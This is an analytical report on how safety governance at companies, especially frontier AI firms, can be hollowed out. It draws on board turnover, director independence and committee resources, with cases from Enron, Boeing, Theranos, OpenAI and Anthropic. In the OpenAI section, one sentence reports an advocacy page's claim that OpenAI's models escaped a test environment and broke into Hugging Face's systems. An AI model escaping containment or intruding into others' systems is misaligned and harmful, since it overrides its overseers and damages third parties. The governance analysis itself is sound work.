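# Observable signs that a company's safety governance is being hollowed out

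## What a safety governance structure is and how it loses its force

A safety governance structure is the set of people, bodies and rules inside a company that can delay, change or stop the company's actions for safety reasons. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have had such structures for decades. Some companies that build the most capable AI systems have added unusual ones. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation controls the business, and at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a trust elects most of the directors. Both arrangements are meant to let somebody inside the company refuse a profitable but dangerous step.

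A safety governance structure is hollowed out when it remains in place on paper but gradually loses its power to change decisions. For example, the safety committee still meets and the policy is still on the website, but a launch that the committee would once have stopped now goes ahead.

People outside the company rarely see that power being used. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says that companies have to publish so little that it is very hard to know how well they are governed. Outsiders do see signs, such as a resignation, an amended rule or a report that never appears, but these range from very informative to almost meaningless.

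### Five parts and one release

Northlight, an invented company, plans to release a new AI model on 1 March. In February its testers find that the model can guide an untrained person through an attack on a water plant's software. Five parts of the company's structure now determine whether Northlight keeps the release date.

One is the flow of information. The people who can act on the testers' finding have to receive all of it before they decide.

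Northlight also has a published safety policy that sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. The policy forbids releasing a model with this ability until certain safeguards are in place. The testers therefore only have to show that the finding meets the threshold, without arguing about how much a water plant matters.

A governance structure also has decision points, where a particular person or group can stop a release. At Northlight, the head of safety must sign a form before any launch, and a board committee can halt a launch even after the signature. The head of safety can block a release just by not signing, but the committee has to step in and oppose a launch that is already scheduled.

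The committee needs its own staff and money. If the chief engineer objects that the testers' method was unrealistic, a committee with six staff and a computing budget can rerun the test within a week, while a committee of three directors who share an assistant has to decide whom to believe without rerunning it.

The remaining part of a safety governance structure is independent people. An independent director is a board member who does not work for the company and has no tie to it that would sway their judgment. If two of the three committee members owe their seats to the chief executive, or own shares that would triple in value after the launch, they may find the same report less alarming.

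Each of these can fail while it stays on the organisation chart. Someone condenses forty pages of test results into one slide and leaves out the water plant. Management raises the threshold in the policy on 20 February. The head of safety's signature becomes advisory, or the sign-off meeting moves to the week after marketing announces the date. The committee's staff leave and nobody hires replacements. A director with doubts retires, and an old colleague of the chief executive takes the seat. In each case the model ships on 1 March, and a visitor on 2 March would still find a policy, a committee and a record of the sign-off.

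The structure mostly needs all five parts to work, so it is less reliable than any one of them. If each part works 90% of the time and failures are unrelated, all five work together only about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). This estimate is rough because one part sometimes covers for another, as when a stubborn director tracks down a report that nobody sent. But the parts are much less able to cover for each other when the same executive picks the directors, sets the committee's budget and edits the slides, because then they tend to fail together.

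### Formal and effective power

Formal power is what the documents entitle a person or body to do, and effective power is what that person or body can bring about when they try.

The AI industry's best-known gap between the two appeared at OpenAI in November 2023. Fan and Nguyen (2025) reconstruct the events in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the next day investors and employees were pressing for his return. On 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new research lab there, and nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, under an initial board of three that included only one member of the old board, Adam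 D'Angelo.

The directors had the right to dismiss Altman and used it, but they had no power over the staff, and without the staff there was little left to govern. They were defeated without any change to the company's bylaws (its internal rules, often unpublished). The episode is weaker evidence about safety than its fame suggests. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. A board with a better explanation might also have prevailed.

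Formal power still matters, partly because it protects the person who refuses. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, in Gadinis's view they would have breached their duties to shareholders by rejecting his offer, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its charter (the founding document filed with the state) is meant to avoid that bind by giving directors a lawful reason to refuse, but it doesn't ensure that any director will want to.

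Effective power is hard to observe because most of the time nobody tests it. Until someone does, a strong committee and a weak one can have identical records. A committee that has never stopped a release may have had no reason to stop one, or its members may have learned not to try. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

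### Decoupling

*Institutionalized Organizations*, a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, offers a general explanation of why a company would keep paying for a structure that no longer does anything. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations of the same type have the same offices and procedures, whether or not these help with the work, because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as the mark of a properly run organisation. An organisation that adopts them gains trust and money, and is harder to blame when something goes wrong.

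The adopted procedures often get in the way of daily work, and different audiences ask for incompatible things. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations cope by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure for show while the work goes on without it. This lasts only as long as nobody looks closely, so goals stay vague, inspections become ceremonial, and people inside and outside the organisation assume one another's good faith. In one of their examples, a hospital comes to focus more on treating patients than on curing them.

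All of this can happen without bad faith. The members of a decoupled safety committee may work hard and believe in what they do. Decoupling also implies that the formal structure exists for outsiders and is therefore the last thing to go, so an outside observer learns little from counting committees and policies. It is more useful to look at where the structure should affect the work, for instance at whether any launch date ever moved after the committee met.

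Some evidence links decoupling to executive power. In a 2001 study of large American corporations, James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that companies were more likely to announce share buybacks and not carry them out when top executives had more power over the board. Share buybacks are very different from safety, but the same mechanism (a public commitment, weak directors and no follow-through) easily applies to both.

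Fan and Nguyen propose a popular remedy, which is to change corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. Meyer and Rowan would expect a company to keep such a committee for show if it exists because the law requires one. That is a reason for the law to guarantee staff, money and access to information as well, rather than a reason to do without the committee.

### Weak, weakening or under reform

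Meyer and Rowan mostly had in mind structures that were ceremonial from early on. Hollowing out is a change over time, and outsiders can easily confuse it with two other situations.

Some governance structures were weak from the start rather than hollowed out later. Mark Zuckerberg has controlled a majority of the votes at Meta since before its shares began trading in 2012. That may be a bad arrangement, but Meta's directors did not lose power over him, because they never had it.

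Showing that a governance structure is weakening takes at least two observations, an earlier one in which it could change decisions and a later one in which it could not. A single observation can mislead in either direction. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a design in which the trust would at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and eventually three. Someone who looked only at the first stage could have concluded that the trust was powerless, even though its formal power was due to grow.

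Legitimate reform also changes the documents and sometimes takes a power away from someone. A company that replaces a clumsy test with a better one does not hollow out its governance. If another body in the structure now holds the power, the change may be sound. Suspicion is reasonable if the power disappeared, or if the people who lost it were not free to object in public. Timing also matters. Northlight's management adopted its higher threshold on 20 February, nine days before the launch. The same text would have given much less reason for suspicion if the company had adopted it in October, after months of open consultation.

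Whether a change seems to strengthen or weaken governance can depend on what it is compared with. In October 2025, OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for their not opposing its restructuring. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the nonprofit's role better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. That comparison does not establish whether the settlement protects the role better than the arrangement in place before those proposals.

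An indicator is something observable that is more likely when a structure is being hollowed out than when it is sound. The ratio of those two likelihoods measures how strong the indicator is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the head of safety quits in a given year at 10% of companies with sound structures and at 30% of companies where the structure is losing its power. A resignation is then three times as likely in the bad case, so an observer who began with odds of one to nine (10%) that the structure was being hollowed out should move to one to three (25%), which justifies a closer look but is far from proof.

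A leading indicator, such as cuts to a safety team a year before a release, appears before the harm and early enough to act on. A lagging indicator, such as an accident or a court case, appears with the harm or after it. The same sign can be leading for employees but lagging for everyone else. Some Boeing employees mocked the design of the 737 MAX airliner in internal messages before the first of its two fatal crashes, but Boeing made those messages public only in January 2020, ten months after the second crash.

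### Enron, Boeing and Theranos

Much of what is known about these signs comes from companies that failed and then had to disclose their internal records. Three of these companies come up repeatedly below. Because all three failed, they can show what a sign looked like before a failure, but not how often the same sign appears at companies that don't fail.

Enron began as a pipeline company in 1985 and became a trader in gas, electricity and much else. For 2000 it reported about $100 billion in revenue. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that did business with Enron and helped it keep debt and losses out of its accounts. In November 2001 Enron corrected more than four years of its published results, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy, the largest in American history until then. In July 2002 a US Senate subcommittee concluded that the board had seen many signs of questionable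 conduct over several years and chosen to ignore them.

A Boeing 737 MAX airliner flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, in the United States for twenty months. In September 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and management, as well as poor oversight by the US regulator. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, and another federal investigation followed.

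Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003. The company claimed that its machines could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, and by 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion. In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. Federal inspectors then found failings in its California laboratory that put patients in immediate jeopardy. In March 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged Holmes and the company with fraud. Theranos dissolved later that year, and in January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

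### Five AI companies in December 2026

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, which has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation holds 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director of the business, though many of the Foundation's own directors also sit on that board. The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. If the committee does not step in, Altman or a designated alternative decides, on the advice of an internal group. The committee's power can therefore lapse through disuse. The terms may also change. One expert told Fortune (2026) that if the structure got in the way of a stock market listing, it would be no surprise for OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement.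 The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects that listing in 2027.

**Anthropic.** Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, made up of financially disinterested trustees, elects and removes four of the seven directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. One of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The board's safety and risk committee has two members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and the company uses an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. It is less clear who makes the final decision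 on a risky release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no shareholders or public charter of its own to protect it. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but Google ended those talks in 2021. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation in which Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the votes. Under DeepMind's safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a danger threshold is reviewed by internal councils, which answer to the same management that wants the product. Google's motto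 "Don't Be Evil" had no legal force, as Ortutay points out, even though it appeared in the company's 2004 investor prospectus.

**Meta.** Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive, and he controls the majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Meta is not a public benefit corporation. It published the Frontier AI Framework, a safety policy for its most capable models, in February 2025, and management applies the policy. Meta's Oversight Board reviews content decisions on its social networks and has no say over the release of AI models. The company's directors could object to a release, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose them.

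**xAI.** xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, at first as a subsidiary (TaxProf Blog, 2026). It took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), and in October Musk said the name would change again, to SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). It is therefore governed as part of SpaceX. SpaceX has been a listed company since June, and its *S-1/A*, a version of its listing document, confirms that Musk has enough votes to elect the entire board. Only a class of shares that he controls can remove him from office, and the company need not have a majority of independent directors (Tully, 2026, *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*). A director who tried to stop a model release against Musk's wishes would keep the seat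 only as long as Musk allowed. This arrangement may change soon. *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (Rao and Hoffman, 2026) reported in October that SpaceX might combine with Tesla, Musk's car company, and by late November the negotiators were aiming for a deal before the end of the year, according to Parekh.

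## Turnover and independence among directors and trustees

Outsiders can follow the people in a safety governance structure more easily than its other four parts. Companies usually announce who joins the board, and a listed company in the United States must also disclose who leaves. It is harder to learn whether the remaining directors could still refuse a dangerous step, since a list of names does not show this.

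### What makes a director independent

Directors risk little by objecting if the chief executive does not control their income, career or seat. American stock exchanges have rules based on this idea. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, a director is not independent if, in the last three years, they have worked for the company or received more than $120,000 from it in a year on top of their board fees. The same applies if they work for a business whose trade with the company exceeded $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three years. The board then judges whether any other relationship matters. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, has similar rules with different limits.

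These limits allow large business ties. The chief executive of a bank with $20 billion in revenue would pass the 2% test even if the bank did $400 million of business a year with the company. The tests also don't cover a director's gratitude for the seat or hope for a job later.

A board can lose its independence in three ways. A director who objects may leave. A new director may know less about the work than their predecessor, or owe more to the people running the company. Or the board's membership may stay the same while directors who were independent when they joined build up business ties to the company over the following years. Resignations get most of the attention because they happen on a particular day and somebody has to announce them.

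### Theranos

Avie Tevanian, a former head of software at Apple, joined the board of Theranos in 2006. The journalist John Carreyrou describes what followed in *Bad Blood* (2018), partly from Tevanian's own account. Elizabeth Holmes, the chief executive, kept showing the directors forecasts of revenue from drug companies, but the revenue did not arrive. When Tevanian asked to see the contracts, he was told that lawyers were reviewing them. In the autumn of 2007 the chairman, Donald Lucas, told him that Holmes wanted him off the board. Tevanian showed Lucas the past year's contradictory forecasts. Lucas suggested that he resign, and he did.

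Theranos then pressed Tevanian to give up his right to buy some shares that a departing co-founder was selling and that Holmes wanted for herself. In a parting letter, Tevanian asked Lucas to tell the other directors what happened to people who did not go along with her.

The director who left Theranos's board eight years before the Wall Street Journal's report was the one asking questions. He had asked whether the product had customers and never got an answer. His departure was a strong warning sign, but Theranos was a private company with no duty to explain it, so almost nobody outside could have learned anything from it.

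According to Carreyrou, two executives warned the remaining directors early in 2008 that the forecasts were unrealistic, and the directors decided to replace Holmes as chief executive. She talked them out of it in about two hours.

From 2011 Elizabeth Holmes filled the Theranos board with much more famous people. George Shultz, a former secretary of state, joined first, and Henry Kissinger, the former defence secretary William Perry, the former senator Sam Nunn and General James Mattis followed. In 2014 the journalist Roger Parloff wrote that, at least for public service, it might be the most illustrious board in American corporate history. Bill Frist had been a heart surgeon before he became a senator, and William Foege was an epidemiologist, but neither had run a diagnostic laboratory. Directors who can't judge whether a blood test works have to rely on someone who can, and Theranos's directors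 usually relied on Holmes.

In December 2013 Elizabeth Holmes, the chief executive of Theranos, obtained 100 votes for each of her shares, which gave her 99.7% of the total. Carreyrou writes that the board then could not even reach a quorum without her. George Shultz, a director, later testified that the board never took votes because Holmes was going to decide anyway. In 2008 the directors could have dismissed her but backed down. By 2014 they no longer had that power, although the list of members made the board look far stronger.

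### Enron

Watching only for resignations would not have revealed the problems with Enron's board. The Senate subcommittee's July 2002 report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*, describes fifteen directors, several of whom had served Enron or its predecessors for twenty years or more. The directors told investigators that they got on well, and could recall only two occasions in many years when anyone had voted against the rest. The board also had expertise in accounting, since Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, was an accounting professor and a former dean of Stanford's business school.

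Enron valued each director's pay in 2000 at about $350,000 in cash and shares, more than twice the average for a listed American company. Some directors also had other ties, which the subcommittee listed:

- Enron paid John Urquhart $493,914 for consulting in 2000 alone, and it had paid Lord Wakeham, a former British cabinet minister, a retainer of $6,000 a month since 1996.
- Enron and its chairman, Kenneth Lay, had given nearly $600,000 in five years to a Texas cancer centre. Two directors had served as its president.
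- Herbert Winokur sat on the board of an oilfield equipment company that sold goods to Enron's subsidiaries.
- Wendy Gramm worked at a university research centre that received donations from Enron and from Lay's family foundation.

The subcommittee concluded that such ties had compromised the board's independence. But it was writing after the bankruptcy, when every tie looked bad, and many sound companies give money to a director's favourite hospital. The gifts to Gramm's centre came to little more than $50,000 over several years, which seems too little to have swayed anyone's judgment. Urquhart's fees are more concerning because they exceeded what he earned as a director. Enron disclosed the consulting payments in its annual statements to shareholders, so outsiders could have read about them well before the collapse.

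Jeffrey Skilling resigned as Enron's chief executive in August 2001 after six months in the post, giving personal reasons. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than four months later, so his resignation came too late for most employees and shareholders to do much in response.

### What larger samples show

The cases of Theranos and Enron support opposite conclusions, so it helps to look at how often trouble follows when an outside director leaves. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz studied this at American listed companies in *The Dark Side of Outside Directors* (2010). They suspected that outside directors, who have reputations to protect and other work to do, leave when they see trouble coming. They looked for surprise departures, mainly those of directors under 70, because retirement does not easily explain why they left. They then compared what happened next at these companies with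 what happened at others.

After a surprise departure, the company was nearly 20% more likely to have to correct its published earnings. It was also more likely to face a federal class action for securities fraud, and its shares and operating results did worse.

If 10% of comparable companies would have to correct their earnings anyway (a hypothetical figure), a 20% rise brings the share to about 12% after a surprise departure. Such a departure is then roughly 1.2 times as likely at a company heading for a correction as at one that isn't, so a single resignation should raise an observer's suspicion only slightly.

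A later version of the study examined whether losing a director causes the trouble or whether directors leave because they foresee it. It used directors' deaths as a comparison, since these have nothing to do with a company's prospects. If the loss itself did the damage, the same problems should follow a death. The evidence fitted better with directors leaving because they foresee trouble. That makes resignations more useful as a sign, because they reflect some of what the director knew, but it also suggests that persuading an unhappy director to stay would not fix much.

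In *Boardroom Brawls*, Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen studied a much narrower group, directors who left American companies in disputes that became public. Many of the disputes concerned how managers behaved or how the board worked, and shareholders tended to lose money when the news came out. A public dispute is a stronger sign than an unexplained exit, but it is rare because a director who wants to avoid a fight can nearly always cite other commitments.

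Both studies measure financial trouble at listed companies. Applying them to AI safety assumes that a director who hears about a dangerous model behaves much like one who hears about false accounts. That is plausible, but a director can be sued over false accounts fairly soon, while a dangerous model may never affect them personally.

### OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

At the start of 2023, OpenAI's board had nine members, three of whom worked for the company. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March because his investments in other AI companies created conflicts of interest. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, left the same month, and former congressman Will Hurd left in the summer to run for president. The New York Times later reported that the remaining directors could not agree on replacements.

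None of these exits looks like a protest, but together they reduced the outside directors from six of nine board members to three of six, too few to outvote the employees on the board. To dismiss Altman in November, the outside directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo needed the vote of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Three days later, Sutskever said he regretted his part and signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return.

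In October 2023 Toner, an outside director who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman complained to her about it, and she later said that he had tried to persuade other directors to push her off the board.

When Altman came back, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, when three new outside directors also joined, most of them with careers in large organisations. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that year, bringing technical knowledge that most of the others lacked.

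Two exits in 2025 had little to do with safety. Fidji Simo, who had joined the board in March 2024, left it to run OpenAI's applications business. Summers resigned that November after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune that the current directors are no more constrained than those of 2023. He doubts that they will do anything drastic soon, but thinks that less friendly successors might. The article's claim that Altman selected the current board is slightly overstated, since D'Angelo was a director before the crisis and the first replacements were negotiated with the departing directors. Fried's point still fits the record, because the board has kept the power to dismiss the chief executive but nearly all the directors who once used it have left.

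In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, to the boards of both the Foundation and the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, objects that this may create conflicts of interest because OpenAI's website profiles both men's companies as customers. A bank that has built its services on OpenAI's models would suffer if the Foundation held back the next model, although the sums may be small for a bank, and a customer can also be a demanding supervisor.

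The coalition also complained that OpenAI had not yet named a second director, in addition to Kolter, who would sit only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI's restructuring agreements with the two attorneys general required it to do so within a year. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who had once worked there and been one of Anthropic's first trustees. Christiano attends the business's board meetings without a vote, according to Stokel-Walker.

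Critics and supporters disagree sharply about this appointment. The advocacy page *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges that OpenAI met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline, but calls the appointment the bare minimum. It says the appointment may have been a public relations move, because it came soon after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

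In OpenAI's defence, the agreements allow shared directors, who must take yearly training on their duties to each board, and the company filled the seat on time. The agreements also did not require it to choose someone likely to object. Stokel-Walker takes the two separate seats as a sign that OpenAI has recognised the concern about overlap. Christiano's expertise is useful to the board whatever the motive for appointing him, though two directors cannot outvote nine.

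Ties that grew after directors were appointed may matter more than any of these arrivals. About two months after signing the agreements, OpenAI made a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, D'Angelo holds shares in Cerebras, as do Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Taylor runs Sierra, which OpenAI lists as a partner. The holdings to watch are those of D'Angelo and Taylor, because they are supposed to supervise Altman and Brockman, whom nobody expects to be independent of OpenAI.

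These facts do not show that either man voted for his own benefit. Each may have stayed out of the relevant decisions, but outsiders can't easily check. Not For Private Gain points out that the agreements require a majority of the business's directors to be independent but let that board decide which outside interests disqualify someone. The coalition wants OpenAI to publish which directors it counts as independent and by what standard.

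### Anthropic's trust and its directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust adds a step to oversight, because its trustees choose most of the directors who supervise the company. In 2023, Anthropic said that the trust planned to elect its first director that year and would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust's first appointee, Jay Kreps, joined in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, joined in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority.

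The trust therefore met the four-year limit but took about three years to do so. Vacancies among the trustees may have caused part of the delay. The trust had lost two of its five trustees by April 2024 and gained none until Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in June 2025. An outsider could not tell whether the trustees were slow to find good directors or did not want to press the company. Either way, directors the trust had not chosen held most of the board's votes while Anthropic grew from a small laboratory into one of the industry's leaders.

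The trust had taken three years to reach a majority, and it lost that majority when Kreps resigned in May 2026. On 7 October, more than four months later, the trust had still not filled the seat, according to loops. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, generally broke ties. No amendment was needed for this to happen, and the trust could have restored its majority at any time by choosing a director.

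Several people have left the trust and the board since 2023:

| Who left | Role | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Trustee | December 2023 | To avoid conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research institute he ran |
| Paul Christiano | Trustee | April 2024 | To join the US government's AI Safety Institute |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Director | May 2024 | To concentrate on his work at the funder Open Philanthropy |
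| Kanika Bahl | Trustee | January 2026 | End of term |
| Zachary Robinson | Trustee | January 2026 | End of term |
| Jay Kreps | Director | May 2026 | Unclear; loops presumes a conflict of interest |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Trustee | August 2026 | To become an Anthropic executive |

Kreps may have left because of a conflict of interest, though this is only a reasonable guess. He was running the data company Confluent when IBM agreed to buy it, and the deal announcement named Anthropic among the companies Confluent works with (IBM, 2025).

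Bahl and Robinson both praised Anthropic's leaders as they left. Such statements are weak evidence, because people who part on good terms and people who want to avoid a quarrel write similar things. Their departure left the chairman, Neil Buddy Shah, as the only one of the five original trustees still serving.

Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, left the trust for a job at Anthropic, which is why he was missing from lists of the trust in October. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that he had joined the trust and would move to Stanford University in July to lead two of its programmes. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reported that Anthropic made him its first chief global affairs officer on 4 August. He now reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

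Cuéllar's move from trustee to executive raises a concern about independence, though nothing suggests that he disagreed with anyone. Trustees choose the directors who supervise management, and a trustee who might want a job from management has a reason to stay on good terms with it. His move does not prove that this influenced him while he served, but later trustees know that they could move into management too. Simo made the same kind of move at OpenAI. A compulsory gap of a year or two between the two roles would remove most of the doubt about independence.

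The trust added two other people in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on 9 July that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this left one of the five seats empty. Stubbs had a prior connection with the company. As senior adviser on AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he had helped the faculty obtain access to Claude and other leading models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He gave up that role less than three weeks before his appointment to the trust was announced but still sits on the faculty's AI committee. This tie is weak, and is more like the donations at Enron than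 the consulting fees.

Anthropic's trustees are more financially independent than Enron's directors were, because they own no shares in the company. It is less clear that they are equipped to judge AI risk. Anthropic's listing document describes a trust whose members have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four current trustees. Unlike Christiano, none of them made a career in AI safety. They are only partly comparable to the statesmen at Theranos, because trustees can take advice and mainly need to choose good directors. But they would still find it harder to tell whether a candidate for the board understands the dangers.

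Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and trustees have since chosen their successors in consultation with the company. Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or could raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Trustees serve one-year terms, so their colleagues can drop a difficult member by not reappointing them, and an outsider would see only that a term had ended.

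### Telling departures from rotation

Every board has some turnover. If each of seven directors has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, and their reasons are unrelated, there is a 52% chance that at least one will leave and about a 3% chance that three or more will. For a board of nine, like OpenAI's in early 2023, the chance of losing three or more is about 5%. OpenAI had lost three by the November crisis, at least two of them for ordinary reasons. A cluster of exits is therefore worth investigating, though it may be a coincidence.

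Outsiders can check the stated reason for a departure against what the person does next. Hurd did run for president, and Christiano did join the government institute. If a director cites lack of time but takes a similar seat elsewhere within months, the stated reason does not hold up. The person's record also matters. Tevanian's exit was so significant because he had been asking for contracts. Outsiders rarely know what a director asked in a meeting, but they often know who had criticised the company in public or who was the only member with the relevant training.

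The timing of a resignation can help explain it, though mostly in hindsight. A resignation in the weeks before a disputed release is more suspicious than one at the end of a fixed term, but a director who wants to avoid publicity can wait for the term to run out.

Outsiders can often see what happens to a vacated seat more easily than why its holder left. In ordinary rotation, the successor usually has similar knowledge and no closer ties to management, and the balance of votes stays the same. Kreps may have had an innocent reason for leaving Anthropic's board, but his exit mattered because the trust left the seat empty and lost its majority.

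Watching departures in this way would still have missed the problems at Enron. A list of each director's dealings with the company, compared year to year, would have been more useful there. At OpenAI, such a list would have to include the Cerebras shares, the partnership with Sierra and whatever Nubank and BNY pay for OpenAI's models.

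## Safety committees and teams: mandate, staff and money

Even independent directors can't stop a dangerous product if nobody tells them about it, or if they have two hours a quarter to discuss it and no staff to check what they hear. A company can take away a committee's time, staff and information without announcing it, and still list the committee on its website.

### What a committee needs

A safety committee needs a written mandate that sets out which decisions it covers. Suppose the mandate of Northlight's committee covers "model releases". Management can reduce the number of decisions that fall under it without changing the wording, by letting its own engineers use a new model for months before any release or by calling a launch a "preview".

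The committee also needs staff who answer to it, because directors who rely on the product team's analysis will mostly reach the product team's conclusions. Management can leave the committee short-staffed by not filling posts or by lending its staff to another team in a busy month.

A safety committee may receive information that is incomplete or too late. If it gets the testers' full report the evening before it meets, members have little chance to question it.

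Meeting time is easy to overlook. A committee that meets four times a year for two hours has eight hours a year. If the company makes 24 releases a year, that leaves 20 minutes for each, assuming the committee discusses nothing else. If the company doubles its pace of release, the time for each release halves, even if nothing about the committee changes.

The committee's power to compel matters most in a dispute. A few words in an internal document determine whether a launch needs the committee's approval or only its advice. Management has to persuade the committee if approval is required, but can otherwise listen to the advice and launch anyway.

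Outsiders are most likely to notice a change in the mandate, since companies often publish at least a summary of it. Outsiders rarely learn how many people work for a committee or how long it meets.

### Boeing's board and its safety committee

Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Shareholders used a Delaware law to obtain more than 600,000 pages of company records, then sued the directors.

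Under Delaware law, directors breach their duty of oversight if they make no good-faith effort to have the company's main risks reported to them, or if they consciously ignore the warnings they receive. Most suits alleging such a breach fail early, but on 7 September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claims against Boeing's directors go ahead (*In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021). According to The D&O Diary (2021), the court found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board set up no means of overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash in October 2018, and that it ignored warning signs between that crash and the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019.

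Zurn's opinion describes an audit committee that dealt with risk in general but did not regularly discuss aircraft safety. The full board set aside no regular time for the subject either. No rule required management to report on safety, so the directors heard about it when management chose to tell them. After the Lion Air crash, the directors held an optional telephone call in late November. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, they decided to postpone their own investigation until the regulators had finished theirs.

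At that stage of a case, a judge must assume the shareholders' factual claims are true, so Zurn did not find that the directors had broken the law. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes that she dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. The case against the directors settled without a trial, for $237.5 million according to JD Supra. The allegations still deserve some weight because they drew on the board's minutes and emails.

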